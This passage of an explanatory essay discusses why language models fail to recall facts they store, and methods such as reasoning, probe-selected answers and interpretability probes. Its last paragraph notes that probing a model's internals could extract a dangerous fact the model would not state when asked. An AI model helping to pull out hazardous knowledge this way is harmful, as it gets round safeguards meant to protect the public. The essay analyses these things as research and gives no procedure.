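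The most promising way around this is reasoning, because it changes which answers the model is likely to produce. Gekhman and colleagues suggest in *Thinking to Recall* that if reasoning raises the probability of a previously unreachable answer, further training could make that answer common. They also found that favouring lines of reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy. But in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning still left many stored facts out of reach. Larger models stored more facts but weren't necessarily better at recalling them, so making models larger may not be enough to close the gap between what they store and what they can recall.

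Developers could also supply the candidate answers themselves, let the probe choose among them, and fine-tune the model on the probe's choices. The model would then not need to sample the right answer, but developers would have to include it in the list. Even with the right answer included, the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked a wrong candidate first on more than two thirds of the questions, so training on all its choices would teach the model more errors than facts. Numerical answers are easier to handle because a regression probe needs no candidates, and developers could train the model to write the value that the probe outputs.

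All these methods work only if someone has already identified what to read. Developers can't build a reward for a pattern nobody has noticed, or write training examples for a rule nobody has worked out. Once someone has read and understood the rule, training the model to state it would be easy, but that person would no longer need it to. The argument that models can be trained to state what is readable from their internals is therefore strongest for knowledge that a labelled probe can already extract, and weakest for discoveries of the kind Olah hoped to make with a microscope.

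Even a temporary advantage from reading a model's internals can be enough to cause harm. A company selling a model cares whether this method will still be useful next year, but a group that needs one dangerous fact needs it only once. Later training that let anyone get the fact by asking would not undo the harm, and could spread the danger to people who can ask a question but can't train a probe.
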